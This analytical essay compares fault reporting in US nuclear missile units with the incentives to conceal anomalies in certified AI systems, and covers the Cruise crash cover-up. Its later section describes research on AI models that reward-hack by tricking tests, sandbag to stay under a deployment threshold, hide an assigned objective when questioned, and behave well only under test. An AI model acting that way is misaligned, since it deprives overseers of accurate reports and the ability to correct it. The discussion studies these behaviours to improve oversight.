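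Another flagword, Faded Giant, covers radiation releases and overexposure. A unit can downgrade an accident or incident only if the Air Force's safety centre agrees, so a commander can't reclassify a Bent Spear as a Dull Sword without the centre knowing.

Dull Sword covers ordinary equipment faults, such as a hoist that drops its load, a tow vehicle with bad brakes or a malfunction in the arming system of a missile that carries a warhead. It also covers the use of uncertified software on a weapon system that requires nuclear certification. If a flood or earthquake leaves any doubt about a weapon's condition, the unit must report it. At Luke Air Force Base in Arizona, each unit's equipment monitor has five working days to send the base safety office a worksheet on the fault.

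Nuclear units don't have to report flat tyres, dents or false alarms from intrusion sensors. They also don't have to report recognisable failures that the technical manuals already explain how to diagnose and repair, unless the safety manager wants a report. This spares the safety office from handling many routine breakdowns. But a part that fails every month and has a standard fix may lead only to work orders, unless someone recognises a trend that threatens nuclear safety.

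### What a report can cost

The Air Force tries to make reporting less risky for those who report. Its safety investigations serve only to prevent further accidents, and it gathers evidence for discipline or lawsuits separately. Investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality. The Air Force also forbids statistical comparisons of units based on these reports, partly because careless comparisons "can jeopardize accurate reporting". Without that rule, a unit that hid its faults could look safer than one that reported them, as the hypothetical Unit B did.

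Reports still have consequences. A fault that disables a missile takes it off alert, and senior leaders traditionally judge the force partly by how many missiles are on alert. A board investigates the most serious accidents, and its president comes from outside the wing, the base's main operational unit. The board examines the equipment and the people involved, including their training and anything unusual in their previous 72 hours or seven days. Even a Dull Sword report must include codes for any human factors involved. A maintainer who damaged a missile while hung over would therefore have a personal reason to hide the mechanical fault.

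Units also feared inspections. The Department of Defense reviewers found that one person's mistake on a bad day, combined with one inspector's judgement, could fail an entire wing without any clear, critical error. Any misstep led to more inspections. In 2013, Minot's missile wing spent more than 100 days on 32 inspections and similar exercises. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *More Problems Come to Light in Nuclear Community* reports that Malmstrom's missile wing failed an inspection that year because its guards could not quickly retake a captured weapon in an exercise. The failure did not involve equipment, but it gave every unit on the base an example of a failed inspection.

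Headquarters tended to assume that a unit was fully capable unless its commander lowered its readiness rating, which the reviewers found commanders were usually reluctant to do. That finding concerned shortages of trained staff, but commanders might be just as reluctant to lower the rating over broken equipment.

### Reported but not repaired

Many of the faults the reviewers heard about were already on record. Missile crews described launch-centre equipment that had been broken for months or years, and work orders that were at least five years old. Some problems that could shut down a launch centre had recurred for a decade. Troops said the services could take longer to replace a failing piece of test equipment than to field a major weapons system.

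Maintenance crews took extra test sets to the silos in the hope that "one will work", because the silos are far from base and a crew whose test equipment fails there may have to stop work. If each set works on 70% of trips and the sets fail independently, a crew has a 70% chance of being able to do the job with one set, 91% with two and 97% with three. But test sets were already scarce, and crews that took extras left fewer for everyone else. Waiting for parts and for working equipment also lengthened days that routinely ran to 14 or 16 hours.

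This improvisation made the faults harder for senior leaders to see. As long as the missile got its maintenance and stayed on alert, headquarters could conclude that the equipment was good enough. The reviewers thought the force's determination to complete the mission regardless was hiding the long-term effects of the shortages.

The Defense Science Board noted in 2011 that the Air Force called the nuclear mission its first priority but had not yet replaced old support equipment accordingly. It traced part of the trouble to base closures in 1995, which broke up a directorate in San Antonio that had managed nuclear supplies for decades. The Air Force divided the work among six organisations and managed special nuclear parts under its standard supply rules, which removed some of them from the stock lists because demand was low. Getting one of those parts could then take two years, so a fault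 could go unrepaired for a long time even when a maintainer reported it and someone took the report seriously.

The Board's follow-on report found "important improvements" since 2010 in areas including logistics and facilities, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bottom Line*. The 2014 reviewers also found some repairs under way or planned, but few that looked urgent to the people doing the work. That year's reviews produced 175 recommendations, some about key equipment and spare parts. In August 2021 GAO reported continued progress on these, but found that the Pentagon had not decided how to monitor long-standing problems.

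### Fear and futility

People may stay silent about a fault because they fear punishment, or because they have watched work orders go unanswered for five years and expect a report to change nothing. The 2014 reviewers saw grounds for both attitudes. Nuclear personnel told them that incidents with bad publicity drew an immediate and sometimes draconian reaction, followed a few months later by business as usual.

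The earlier inequality can include futility. It assumed that a report puts an end to the harm, H. If the person sees only a chance, b, that anyone will act on the report, they will stay silent when

R > p × S + b × H

Suppose an unreliable test set will create extra work for a maintainer, and he would give up 3 days' pay to avoid that work. Reporting the set takes about an hour, worth 0.1 days' pay, and nobody will punish him for not reporting it, so p × S is zero. He will report the set if he thinks there is more than about a 3% chance that doing so will get it replaced.

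| Maintainer | Cost of reporting | Chance of replacement | Expected benefit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the supply system | 0.1 | 50% | 1.5 | Report |
| Has given up on the supply system | 0.1 | 2% | 0.06 | Silence |
| Broke the set and fears losing certification | 10 | 50% | 1.5 | Silence |

A believable promise of lenient treatment could reduce the cost for the maintainer who broke the set from 10 days' pay to 1, and he would then report it. The same promise would not affect the maintainer who has given up, because he was never afraid. He would start reporting again if he saw the Air Force replacing broken equipment, but the frightened maintainer would still keep quiet.

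Futility can also discourage reports about people, as it may have done with the exam cheating at Malmstrom.

The reviewers' findings show that reporting equipment faults was often futile, but they don't establish that crews stopped reporting them. Someone had filed those old work orders, and the reviewers found people remarkably candid about their problems. A fall in new work orders at a launch centre whose equipment kept failing would be better evidence that crews had given up. The reviewers warned that if the Pentagon delayed fixes it could make quickly, the force would probably hear "The check is in the mail" and risk becoming more disillusioned.

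### The missile accident of May 2014

Late on 16 May 2014, a Minuteman III missile in a silo near Peetz, Colorado, stopped working during a diagnostic test. The next morning, three airmen damaged the missile while trying to find the fault. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Global Strike Command completes accident investigation* (2016) puts the damage at about $1.8 million and attributes it to the team chief, who mistakenly took a step that the technical guidance did not call for. Nobody was hurt, and the Air Force said there was no danger to the public.

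The Air Force removed the missile from its silo and immediately stripped all three airmen of their certification for nuclear work. The certification was probably their qualification as maintainers rather than their standing in the PRP, since they regained it through retraining more than a year later. Even so, the accident shows that people can lose their certification over a problem with a machine.

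The Department of Defense reviewers were close to finishing when the accident happened, and they delivered their report 16 days later, on 2 June. The Air Force had not told them about the accident. The Associated Press, which had been asking about the accident for more than a year, revealed the omission in January 2016 in a story CBS News ran as *Air Force withheld nuclear "mishap" from Pentagon team*. An Air Force spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel John Sheets, said the accident "was going through the investigative process" when the review teams visited the missile bases.

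An unfinished investigation justifies withholding the cause of an accident, but not the fact that it happened. Under the Air Force's current rules, the first message about an accident should describe what happened but not why. Those rules are newer than the accident, but the Air Force could have made the same distinction in 2014.

The accident was also relevant to the review. The reviewers objected that maintainers needed too many technical documents for many single tasks, and recommended one document per task. After the accident, the Air Force strengthened its technical guidance and changed its training. An example from that month might have made the reviewers' recommendation more persuasive.

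It is unclear whether anyone meant to deceive the reviewers. Officers may have been following a habit of not discussing open investigations. The Air Force's later secrecy was more clearly deliberate. Another Associated Press story, infonews.ca's *Air Force*, reports that Sheets first assured reporters the accident report would be public, as Air Force regulations required. The Air Force then refused a freedom-of-information request, and in November 2015 General Robin Rand classified the report. Pentagon leaders and members of Congress received briefings that December.

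The date and cost of the accident apparently did not need to be secret, since the Air Force eventually released both, though technical details of how to damage a nuclear missile may well deserve secrecy. The Air Force had been more open about a May 2008 fire at another F.E. Warren launch site, which caused about $1 million in damage. It published the investigators' findings about five months after that fire, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

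The Air Force also refused to say which category the 2014 accident fell into. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, thought it could have been a Bent Spear if the missile was physically damaged. He added that the omission raised the question of what other accidents the reviewers had missed.

### Machine faults and personal problems compared

Nuclear personnel seem to have hidden equipment faults less than personal problems, at least when nobody was to blame for the fault. A crew member who reports a broken console loses little and may get a working one. Keeping quiet would achieve little, because the next crew will find the same fault. An operator who reports insomnia, however, risks losing certification and may be able to hide the problem by saying nothing.

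People have more reason to hide a fault when they could be blamed for it. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that leaders have strong incentives to blame low-level operators for accidents, because this clears the leaders of responsibility and because firing an operator usually costs less than changing a dangerous procedure. Operators who know this have good reason not to report safety incidents.

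Sagan's example from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is much more serious than a broken console. Officers at Malmstrom rigged their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them immediately and on their own, a grave violation of the safety rules. During an investigation after the crisis, someone altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out. Connor's *Military \`bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis* reports that Sagan called this a cover-up. Nobody involved could report the missiles' dangerous condition without confessing to misconduct.

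The 2014 accident only partly fits Sagan's argument. The Air Force blamed the team chief and decertified his crew, but it also changed its guidance and let all three return to nuclear duty. The airmen could hardly have hidden $1.8 million of damage to a missile that had already failed a test, so the case is weak evidence of whether they would have reported a smaller mistake. Their superiors learned of the accident but kept it from outsiders. By then the Air Force had a reputation to protect, because the reviewers were examining its management of the whole missile force.

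The evidence probably overstates how open people were about equipment faults. A five-year-old work order is on record because somebody filed it, but a maintainer who drops a part and quietly puts it back leaves no record. Independent checks of equipment that units had reported as sound would better show how many faults they missed or concealed.

Other faults go unreported because nobody notices them. Nobody discovered the 2008 fire for five days. It started with a loose connection on a battery charger, burned through wires in a monitoring cable and charred another cable in several places.

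## Would operators and vendors hide anomalies? The argument premise by premise

Missile crews seem to have reported broken consoles fairly openly, and a certified machine-learning system is also a piece of equipment. But an anomaly in such a system can cost someone a certification, much as insomnia can cost a missile operator his. The argument that people would hide anomalies for this reason has four premises and a conclusion:

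1. Losing the certification is costly to whoever sees the anomaly.
2. That person or company knows something the certifier does not.
3. A report puts the certification at risk.
4. Concealment is unlikely to come to light.
5. Therefore, people will report fewer anomalies than they see.

The operator, the operator's commander and the vendor may each see an anomaly, but their interests differ, so the premises need testing separately for each.

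No published work seems to have compared nuclear personnel with certified software in this way. Writers on AI and nuclear weapons mostly worry about other things. For example, Shanahan (2026) argues in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* that the greatest risks may come from AI changing what commanders believe and speeding up their decisions, rather than from AI with direct authority over weapons.

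### AI in nuclear command today

No machine-learning component is publicly known to have been certified for nuclear command. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), a journal article, notes that the public does not know how any particular country uses AI for specific tasks in nuclear command and control. In March 2025, the head of US Strategic Command, which is in charge of the country's nuclear forces, spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting" machine learning in nuclear systems (quoted in Hays, *On the Precipice*, 2026). This suggests that the gap still existed.

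Air Force planners also describe AI as a future addition. In TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, Major General Ty Neuman says that AI "has to be part of" the next generation of nuclear command systems. Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (November 2026) still described existing early-warning systems as semi-automated and treated how to integrate AI as an open question.

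AI may already influence nuclear decisions from outside the command system. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) describes it as entering parts of the nuclear enterprise through intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support. Governments may also have certified systems in secret. There is no public case to test the premises against, so the example here is hypothetical. Suppose a vendor supplies 200 copies of the vehicle-recognition program, ten to each of 20 units. The certifier has approved the program for all weather and expects about 5% of its labels to be wrong, but the program makes far more mistakes in snow.

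### What each party stands to lose

The operator usually has the least to lose. The certification belongs to the software, so a sergeant who reports that the software mislabels trucks keeps his job and may get a better tool. His position is much like that of the maintainer with the unreliable test set. But if he passed on a wrong label without checking it, he also has to admit his own lapse when he reports the anomaly.

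An operator may also like the tool. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), which proposes a framework for dealing with dangerous AI models already in use, warns that users may come to depend on a new model's capabilities. If losing the tool would mean identifying trucks by eye for a month, the operator has some reason to overlook a few bad labels.

A commander has to keep the unit ready. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, the current head of Strategic Command, Correll, wants more new tools to become capabilities "a commander refuses to deploy without." A commander who felt that way about the recognition program would have good reason to withhold a report that might get it suspended, much like the Army company commander who put off drug testing in 1982. It is easier for a commander to be honest if the unit's soldiers can still identify vehicles well by eye.

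The vendor has the most to lose. O'Brien and colleagues list several reasons an AI developer might hesitate to withdraw a model. Withdrawal can break customers' own products and damage the developer's reputation. Revenue stops during the outage, and customers may move to a competitor. The developer may also face legal trouble if its contracts don't clearly allow the withdrawal. Meanwhile, less cautious rivals can keep selling. These reasons are not evidence of how often companies have hesitated.

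A vendor can also gain from reporting. An accident caused by a fault it knew about could cost far more than a month's revenue, and a vendor that charges for repairs might make money by reporting the fault. People inside the company may also disagree about reporting. An engineer who finds the snow problem may want to tell the certifier, but the manager responsible for the contract makes the decision.

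### Who knows about the fault

A missile operator knows how badly he slept, but his certifying official does not. Knowledge about software is spread across more people. The operator can see that the program has misidentified a truck as a tank, and the vendor may know that few of the training images contained snow. Neither fact is enough on its own to reveal the fault, and the certifier may not know either one.

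The Nuclear Threat Initiative similarly says that the people who build the most advanced AI models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators and policymakers do not understand advanced AI. Some anomalies will therefore go unreported without anyone hiding them.

Operators may also fail to notice wrong labels. People tend to trust a computer's output too much, a habit called automation bias, and Shanahan thinks the most advanced models increase it. An operator who trusts the program has little reason to look at the truck himself. Protecting him from punishment would not lead him to report a wrong label he hasn't noticed.

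The certifier of a machine-learning system can keep its own copy of the program and test it on pictures of trucks in snow without asking the vendor. This is a big advantage over an official certifying an airman, who can't be copied and tested in this way. The vendor's private knowledge therefore matters much less for any fault that the certifier thinks to test for.

Testing is less useful for finding faults that nobody has imagined. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that governments may no longer be able to assume they can adequately test the technologies in their nuclear systems. O'Brien and colleagues add that some risks appear only when a model interacts with other systems, and that a deceptive AI might recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

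### When an odd output counts as a fault

An engineer can in principle trace a conventional program's wrong output back to its cause. A machine-learning system's rules are contained in a vast set of numbers adjusted during training. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* explains that people generally can't turn those numbers into rules they understand. They have to judge the system by its outputs, and they can recognise a bad output only if they have another way to find out the truth.

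Suppose one copy of the recognition program labels 40 vehicles on a snowy day and gets five wrong. At the approved error rate of 5%, we would expect two errors. But a copy working normally would make five or more about 4.8% of the time, so on an ordinary day roughly ten of the 200 copies would do this badly. The operator could reasonably attribute the errors to chance.

If the same copy made 35 errors in 280 labels over a snowy week, when the expected number is 14, chance would be a very poor explanation. But someone would have to know what each vehicle really was and count the week's errors.

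This uncertainty makes silence safer for someone who does suspect a fault because, as in Dye's model, a party with bad news can pass for one with no news. A vendor that noticed the errors in snow can say it took them for the normal 5%, and the certifier may be unable to prove otherwise. A member of the Personnel Reliability Program who hides a diagnosis, by contrast, can hardly claim later that he never had one.

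A system can also be badly wrong while working as designed. In November 1979, a training tape ended up in a working US nuclear command computer and caused a false alarm. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI responsible for combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack. A realistic tape produces the same data as an attack, so people had to look beyond the sensors to recognise the mistake. The vendor of such an AI could truthfully say that its software had no defect. The false alarm would still be an anomaly, because whoever approved the system would have assumed that its data came from real sensors.

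### What a report sets in motion

A report need not end a certification. O'Brien and colleagues describe five kinds of restriction that a developer can place on a model already in use:

- blocking particular users
- limiting how often people can use it
- removing some of its capabilities or features
- forbidding certain uses
- shutting it down completely

A certifier could similarly forbid the recognition program only in snow. A person's certification is harder to divide this way, because a commander can't take an exhausted missile operator off only the dangerous part of an alert.

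Learned software is at a disadvantage when it needs repair. Replacing the brakes on a tow vehicle leaves the rest of it unchanged, and an airman whose knee has healed is still the person his commander certified. But retraining the recognition program on pictures of snow changes numbers that also determine how it labels vehicles in rain or at night. Nobody can inspect those numbers to confirm that only its performance in snow has changed.

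If the certification covers only one version of a system, the vendor may have to repeat the original tests on a new version. O'Brien and colleagues warn that even small updates can be risky if nobody assesses them before release. In a report quoted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the US, British and Canadian nuclear regulators call AI's rapid development "somewhat antithetical" to their industry's slow and methodical way of making changes.

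A vendor that dreads repeating the tests might fix the fault without reporting it. It could add pictures of snow to the training data for the next scheduled update and describe the result as a general improvement. That would remove the danger from then on, but units would not learn that last winter's labels were unreliable, and the certifier would not learn that its tests had missed the fault.

How much a report threatens the certification also depends on whether another program could do the job. If none can, the certifier may tolerate a fault that would otherwise lead to suspension. The vendor then risks less by reporting, but operators may come to see reporting as futile, like maintainers whose work orders go unanswered for years.

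### One report and 200 copies

When one member of a 100-person unit reports insomnia, the unit loses at most 1% of its people. Similarly, a broken camera on one copy of the recognition program takes only that copy out of use. But a flaw in what the program has learned is present in all 200 copies, so one report can take them all out of use.

Suppose the vendor earns $1,000 a day for each copy in use, and retraining and retesting take 30 days. A broken camera that takes 30 days to replace costs the vendor $30,000, while grounding all 200 copies for retraining and retesting costs $6 million. If the certifier finds out that the vendor hid the flaw, the vendor loses its contract, for a total loss of $20 million. Leaving aside any accident, the vendor can expect to lose less by staying silent if it thinks the chance of discovery is below 30%.

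More people are also in a position to discover a shared flaw. Suppose each of the 20 units has a 1% chance of recognising the flaw during the year and telling the certifier. If the units act independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If each unit has a 2% chance, the combined chance is about 33%.

| Situation | Chance the certifier finds out | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Vendor's choice |
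|---|---|---|---|---|
| A report grounds the fleet; each unit has a 1% chance of telling the certifier | 18% | $6 million | $3.6 million | Silence |
| As above, but each unit has a 2% chance | 33% | $6 million | $6.6 million | Report |
| Each unit has a 1% chance, but the certifier forbids use only in snow | 18% | $1.2 million | $3.6 million | Report |
| A report grounds the fleet, but units can report only to the vendor | 0% | $6 million | $0 | Silence |

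In the third case it snows on one day in five, so the vendor loses six days' revenue instead of 30. In the last case the number of units makes no difference, because the vendor can hold back every report. With a fleet, who receives the operators' reports may therefore matter more than how willing each operator is to report.

The chances are also lower if the units don't act independently. The reporting unit has only ten of the 200 copies, so 95% of the lost use falls on other units. Their commanders may resent the report, much as missile crews resented covering for suspended colleagues, and a headquarters that needs the program could discourage all 20 units at once.

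Grounding every copy may still be the right decision, because identical copies that receive the same image will make the same mistake, so a second copy offers no protection. By contrast, if two people each mislabel one truck in 100, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about the same truck only once in 10,000.

### Machines keep logs and have no career to protect

People who doubt the comparison with nuclear personnel might object that software does not fear for its job and can record everything it does. The recognition program could store every image and label, while an airman can choose not to report a bad night.

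Logs record the program's output but don't show whether it was right. Someone has to decide to look at them, find out what the vehicles really were and call the mistakes a fault. The 200 copies each produce 40 labels a day, or 8,000 in total. A reviewer who checks one a minute for eight hours gets through 480, so checking them all would take 17 people.

O'Brien and colleagues warn that AI developers may face this kind of overload, which security teams already associate with burnout and high turnover. Automatic alerts reduce the work, but people start to ignore them if too many are false alarms.

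A modest sample would be enough to find the flaw. If a reviewer checked 400 labels from snowy days and the program got one in eight wrong, as in the earlier example, there would be about 50 errors instead of the expected 20. One person could do this in less than a day if the images were clear enough to judge or someone on the ground had recorded what was there. The amount of data is therefore a poor reason for a vendor not to check.

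The vendor might still prefer not to look, because logs can also show when an engineer opened a file, and after an accident they might prove that the company knew about the fault. An operator with possible sleep apnoea has the same incentive to avoid the clinic, but it could be stronger for a company whose lawyers understand it.

Logs make it riskier to conceal a known fault. After a crash or a mistaken strike, investigators could review the program's outputs, much as the Malmstrom investigators reviewed officers' phone messages. The vendor's risk of being caught might therefore be low in an ordinary year and very high after an accident, unless it controls the logs and can delete them.

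### Who would stay silent

The argument is strongest for a vendor that receives the operators' reports, keeps the logs and could lose a whole fleet's revenue. Cruise, Boeing and Volkswagen each withheld facts from an authority that could restrict their products, which shows that the motive is real. The argument is weaker for a commander, who may have no stake in the vendor's contract but might need the tool.

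For most operators the conclusion doesn't follow, because the first premise is usually false. Some might even report too much. Nuclear personnel could "play the card" to escape duty, and an operator who dislikes the program, or fears that it will replace him, could report every wrong label as an anomaly. With an approved error rate of 5%, he could keep finding examples even if the program performed as approved. Many such reports would make it harder for the certifier to notice the reports from snowy days.

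The premises also give no estimate of how many anomalies would go unreported. A law requiring incident reports would make it riskier to leave an anomaly unreported, but only if someone had recognised it.

### Training a model to report its own errors

Hiding by an operator or vendor might matter less if the system could report its own errors. The recognition program can't explain itself, but large language models, which generate text, can answer questions about their own work. Developers train many of them by reinforcement learning, which gives a model's outputs a score, called a reward, and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model can learn what researchers call reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task properly, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work.

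In December 2025, OpenAI researchers published a training method to reveal such behaviour. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a blog post by four of them, describes the method and some later results. After the model answers, it is asked for a second output, which the researchers call a confession. This lists what a good answer should have achieved, assesses whether the answer did so and mentions any doubts or judgement calls. A second model judges the confession and rewards it only for honesty. The reward for the original answer stays the same whatever the confession reveals.

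Barak and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line on which a wrongdoer can turn himself in, collect a reward and keep the proceeds of the offence. They allow that the judge can be fooled. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem honestly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so that tricking them earns more reward on average. Even if a false confession would fool the judge half the time, an honest confession earns more as long as the judge can verify it more than half the time. This should be fairly easy, because the model can point to the trick it used.

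One experiment deliberately used a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence, such as a letter that alternated between sentences of 12 and 18 words. During training, the model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences even when the real count was different. The judge became worse at spotting answers that broke the rule. Yet the confessions, which the same judge assessed, became more accurate and ended up identifying nearly all of those answers.

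A later version of the training also worked well on most tests that differed from the training tasks. When the model had misbehaved, its confessions became more likely to report the misbehavior and count it as a failure, whereas confessions from a model without the training might have expressed only uncertainty. Training made little difference when the model had done nothing wrong.

One apparent exception resembles the case of a certified person who fears removal. In this test, the model learns that its developers will not deploy it if it scores above 50%, which it can avoid by deliberately giving wrong answers. After training, its confessions seemed less likely to report this properly. In most of the missed cases, the confessions included the fact that the answers were wrong but left out that the model had been trying to stay under the limit. The researchers consider these cases borderline,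 but a certifier who read such a confession would learn about the errors without learning the more important fact that they were deliberate.

The experiments are weaker evidence about concealment than the high scores suggest. The model already confessed quite well before this training, and the researchers found no deliberate omissions when they examined its mistaken confessions from that stage. The tests gave the model opportunities to misbehave but were not designed to make it lie about that afterwards. Training may therefore have made the confessions more thorough without overcoming much dishonesty.

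*Spilling the Beans* (Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger test of concealment, in which the model had something to hide. The researchers first trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to admit factual mistakes it had made in earlier answers. They then gave it a hidden objective during a different task, such as sending the user a particular web link, told it to keep the objective secret, and questioned it afterwards.

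Without the special training, the model lied, and questioning it detected none of the hidden objectives. With the training, detection reached an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1. This score combines the share of real cases found with the share of positive findings that are correct. The trained model also revealed 28% to 100% of the objective's details, compared with none before. But the untrained model was following an instruction to keep the objective secret and had no reward to lose by revealing it, so the study does not test the machine equivalent of losing certification.

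### When a report lowers the reward

OpenAI's design avoids the reporting disincentive by keeping the reward for the task separate from the reward for the confession. Suppose a model has earned a reward of 1 by tricking a test. An honest confession has a 90% chance of earning a further 0.5, while a false one has a 50% chance. The model's total reward would average 1.45 if it confesses honestly and 1.25 if it lies.

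Now suppose that a confession cancels the reward for the original answer. Honesty then brings only 0.45, while lying still brings 1.25, so reinforcement learning would favour concealment even if nobody intended that. Honesty would bring more than lying only if the reward for a successful confession were more than 2.5 times the reward for the task.

Research on reward-seeking suggests this is a realistic worry. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions followed the grader's preferences more. A model with that tendency would probably learn not to mention its errors if the grader marked it down for admitting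 them.

Telling a model to be honest may not be enough to counter this. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) studied AI agents that deceive the people they work for, and found that changing their instructions reduced the deception only a little.

Separate rewards are easier to arrange for software than for an exhausted missile operator, who has to come off alert even if he is honest about his condition. A developer can let a model keep its training score when it confesses and still repair or withdraw it because of what it confessed. But if the developer keeps retraining until the confessions stop, the model may still misbehave and simply no longer confess.

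Confessions are also least reliable in the cases where the recognition program would most need them. Barak and colleagues found that models were less likely to confess when they were confused than when they had broken a rule on purpose. A system that mistakes a snow-covered truck for a tank is confused in this sense, and rewarding honesty cannot make it report an error it has not detected. The researchers also note that a model may answer honestly when asked about a problem but leave out problems that nobody asked about.

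Even an accurate confession goes first to whoever runs the system. If the vendor runs it, someone at the company still has to report the confession to the certifier, which could cost the company $6 million in the fleet example.

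## Makers that hid faults from the authority that approved them

Cruise, Boeing and Volkswagen each kept facts from authorities that understood their software far less well than the companies did. Only Cruise's product relied on machine learning. Fear of losing approval was not always the main motive. Waymo, another robotaxi company, reported faults in its software and kept its cars on the road.

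### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

Cruise, which was about 79% owned by General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. It needed permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the California Public Utilities Commission. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, can investigate such cars and order recalls.

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the light, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked but ran over her and stopped. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, explains in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the car's system did not detect that she was underneath. The software also mistook the impact for a side collision and tried to pull over out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet.

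The Nissan driver caused the first collision, but the dragging resulted from a fault in Cruise's software. Whoever approved the car for driverless use presumably assumed that it would not drive with a person under it.

The fullest account of what happened next is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the utilities commission. The firm, which worked for Cruise and GM, interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents, but did not interview any regulators.

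Cruise's staff learned of the dragging quickly. At 3:45 a.m. an engineering director, Matt Wood, told colleagues in a company chat channel that the car had moved after the impact, and confirmed that he believed the woman had been under it. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. crisis meeting where they discussed this. By 6:28 a.m. staff had a link to a 45-second video of the dragging from nine cameras. Cruise then briefed several authorities that day.

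| Authority | What it learned on 3 October | When Cruise handed over the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The video cut out on a conference call, and nobody mentioned the dragging | That afternoon |
| DMV | Most Cruise staff recall playing the full video with glitches, while the DMV says it ended at the first stop; nobody mentioned the dragging | 13 October |
| Utilities commission | A Cruise employee described the crash by phone without mentioning the dragging | 19 October |
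| City police, fire and transport agencies | They watched the full video without problems and discussed the dragging | Cruise showed it to them that day |

Poor internet connections can't explain the omissions in Cruise's written reports. NHTSA requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise left the dragging out of both its first report, due within a day, and its ten-day report. Cruise first described it in a report on 3 November, a month after the crash.

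The paralegal who drafted the first report said he did not know about the dragging, but one of the people who had to approve it, a deputy general counsel, did. Notes from a meeting that morning record her view that the car's movement was the "biggest issue candidly". The paralegal filed the ten-day report without any lawyer reviewing it, after misreading a colleague's message about the woman's medical condition as confirmation that there was no news at all. Cruise corrected the account only after GM urged it to.

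### Why Cruise's staff stayed silent

According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise meant to let the video "speak for itself". Staff would play it and then answer any questions. When the video failed, the regulators did not know what to ask, and Cruise's staff did not tell them.

The lawyers also blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. Some staff went into briefings without having watched the full video. No senior person was responsible for making sure every authority heard the same facts.

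Concern for Cruise's reputation is the motive with the most direct evidence. Early news stories blamed the Cruise car for the whole accident, and executives spent the night trying to correct them. One executive wrote that the company was "under siege". Cruise's communications staff told reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, and kept repeating this into the afternoon, hours after learning it was false. The head of communications advised against updating the statement because that could set off another round of news coverage.

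The evidence that Cruise feared losing approval is circumstantial. The DMV's director was due at Cruise's offices that morning to discuss expanding the fleet in San Francisco, so a bad impression could have done the company a lot of harm. Cruise's safety and engineering teams also asked that day whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case". A regulator who knew about the dragging might have decided to ground the fleet. But Quinn Emanuel quotes nobody at Cruise saying before the briefings that the company could lose its permit for mentioning the dragging.

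Fear of liability was probably a weaker motive for Cruise's silence toward the DMV. The police had watched the full video the day after the crash, so that silence could hardly have kept the facts from the injured woman's lawyers. Still, staff did raise legal concerns when they debated which video to give the DMV, and Cruise paid the woman $8 million, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024).

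Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Its best argument is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours and showed it to three city agencies, which would make little sense if Cruise were planning to hide the video from the DMV.

That is a good reason to doubt there was a plan, but staff could still take advantage of a failure they had not planned. Before the NHTSA call, they had prepared an answer to a question about the car's movement. Afterwards they marked the subject as not discussed, and nobody phoned NHTSA to raise it. Two interviewees gave Quinn Emanuel second-hand accounts of someone at the DMV meeting expressing relief that the DMV had missed the dragging, and one recalled the phrase "we dodged a bullet".

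In November 2024 Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. The charge concerned the written report rather than the meetings. Companies sometimes accept a charge to avoid the risk of a trial, so the admission does not prove what any particular employee intended.

Whatever the motive, staying silent was a bad decision, because anyone at Cruise who calmly estimated the chance of discovery should have put it close to 100%. NHTSA and three city agencies already had the evidence, and the DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. The argument about hidden anomalies assumes that concealment is unlikely to be discovered, which was not true here.

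### What Cruise lost

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and gave two reasons. The car's behaviour raised doubts about how other Cruise cars would respond to an accident involving a pedestrian, and Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging. An honest briefing would have removed only the second reason, so the DMV might have suspended the permits anyway.

Within days Cruise stopped all its driverless operations, and in November it recalled 950 vehicles. In December it cut 24% of its workforce. Eleven employees who had been directly or indirectly involved in the briefings also left.

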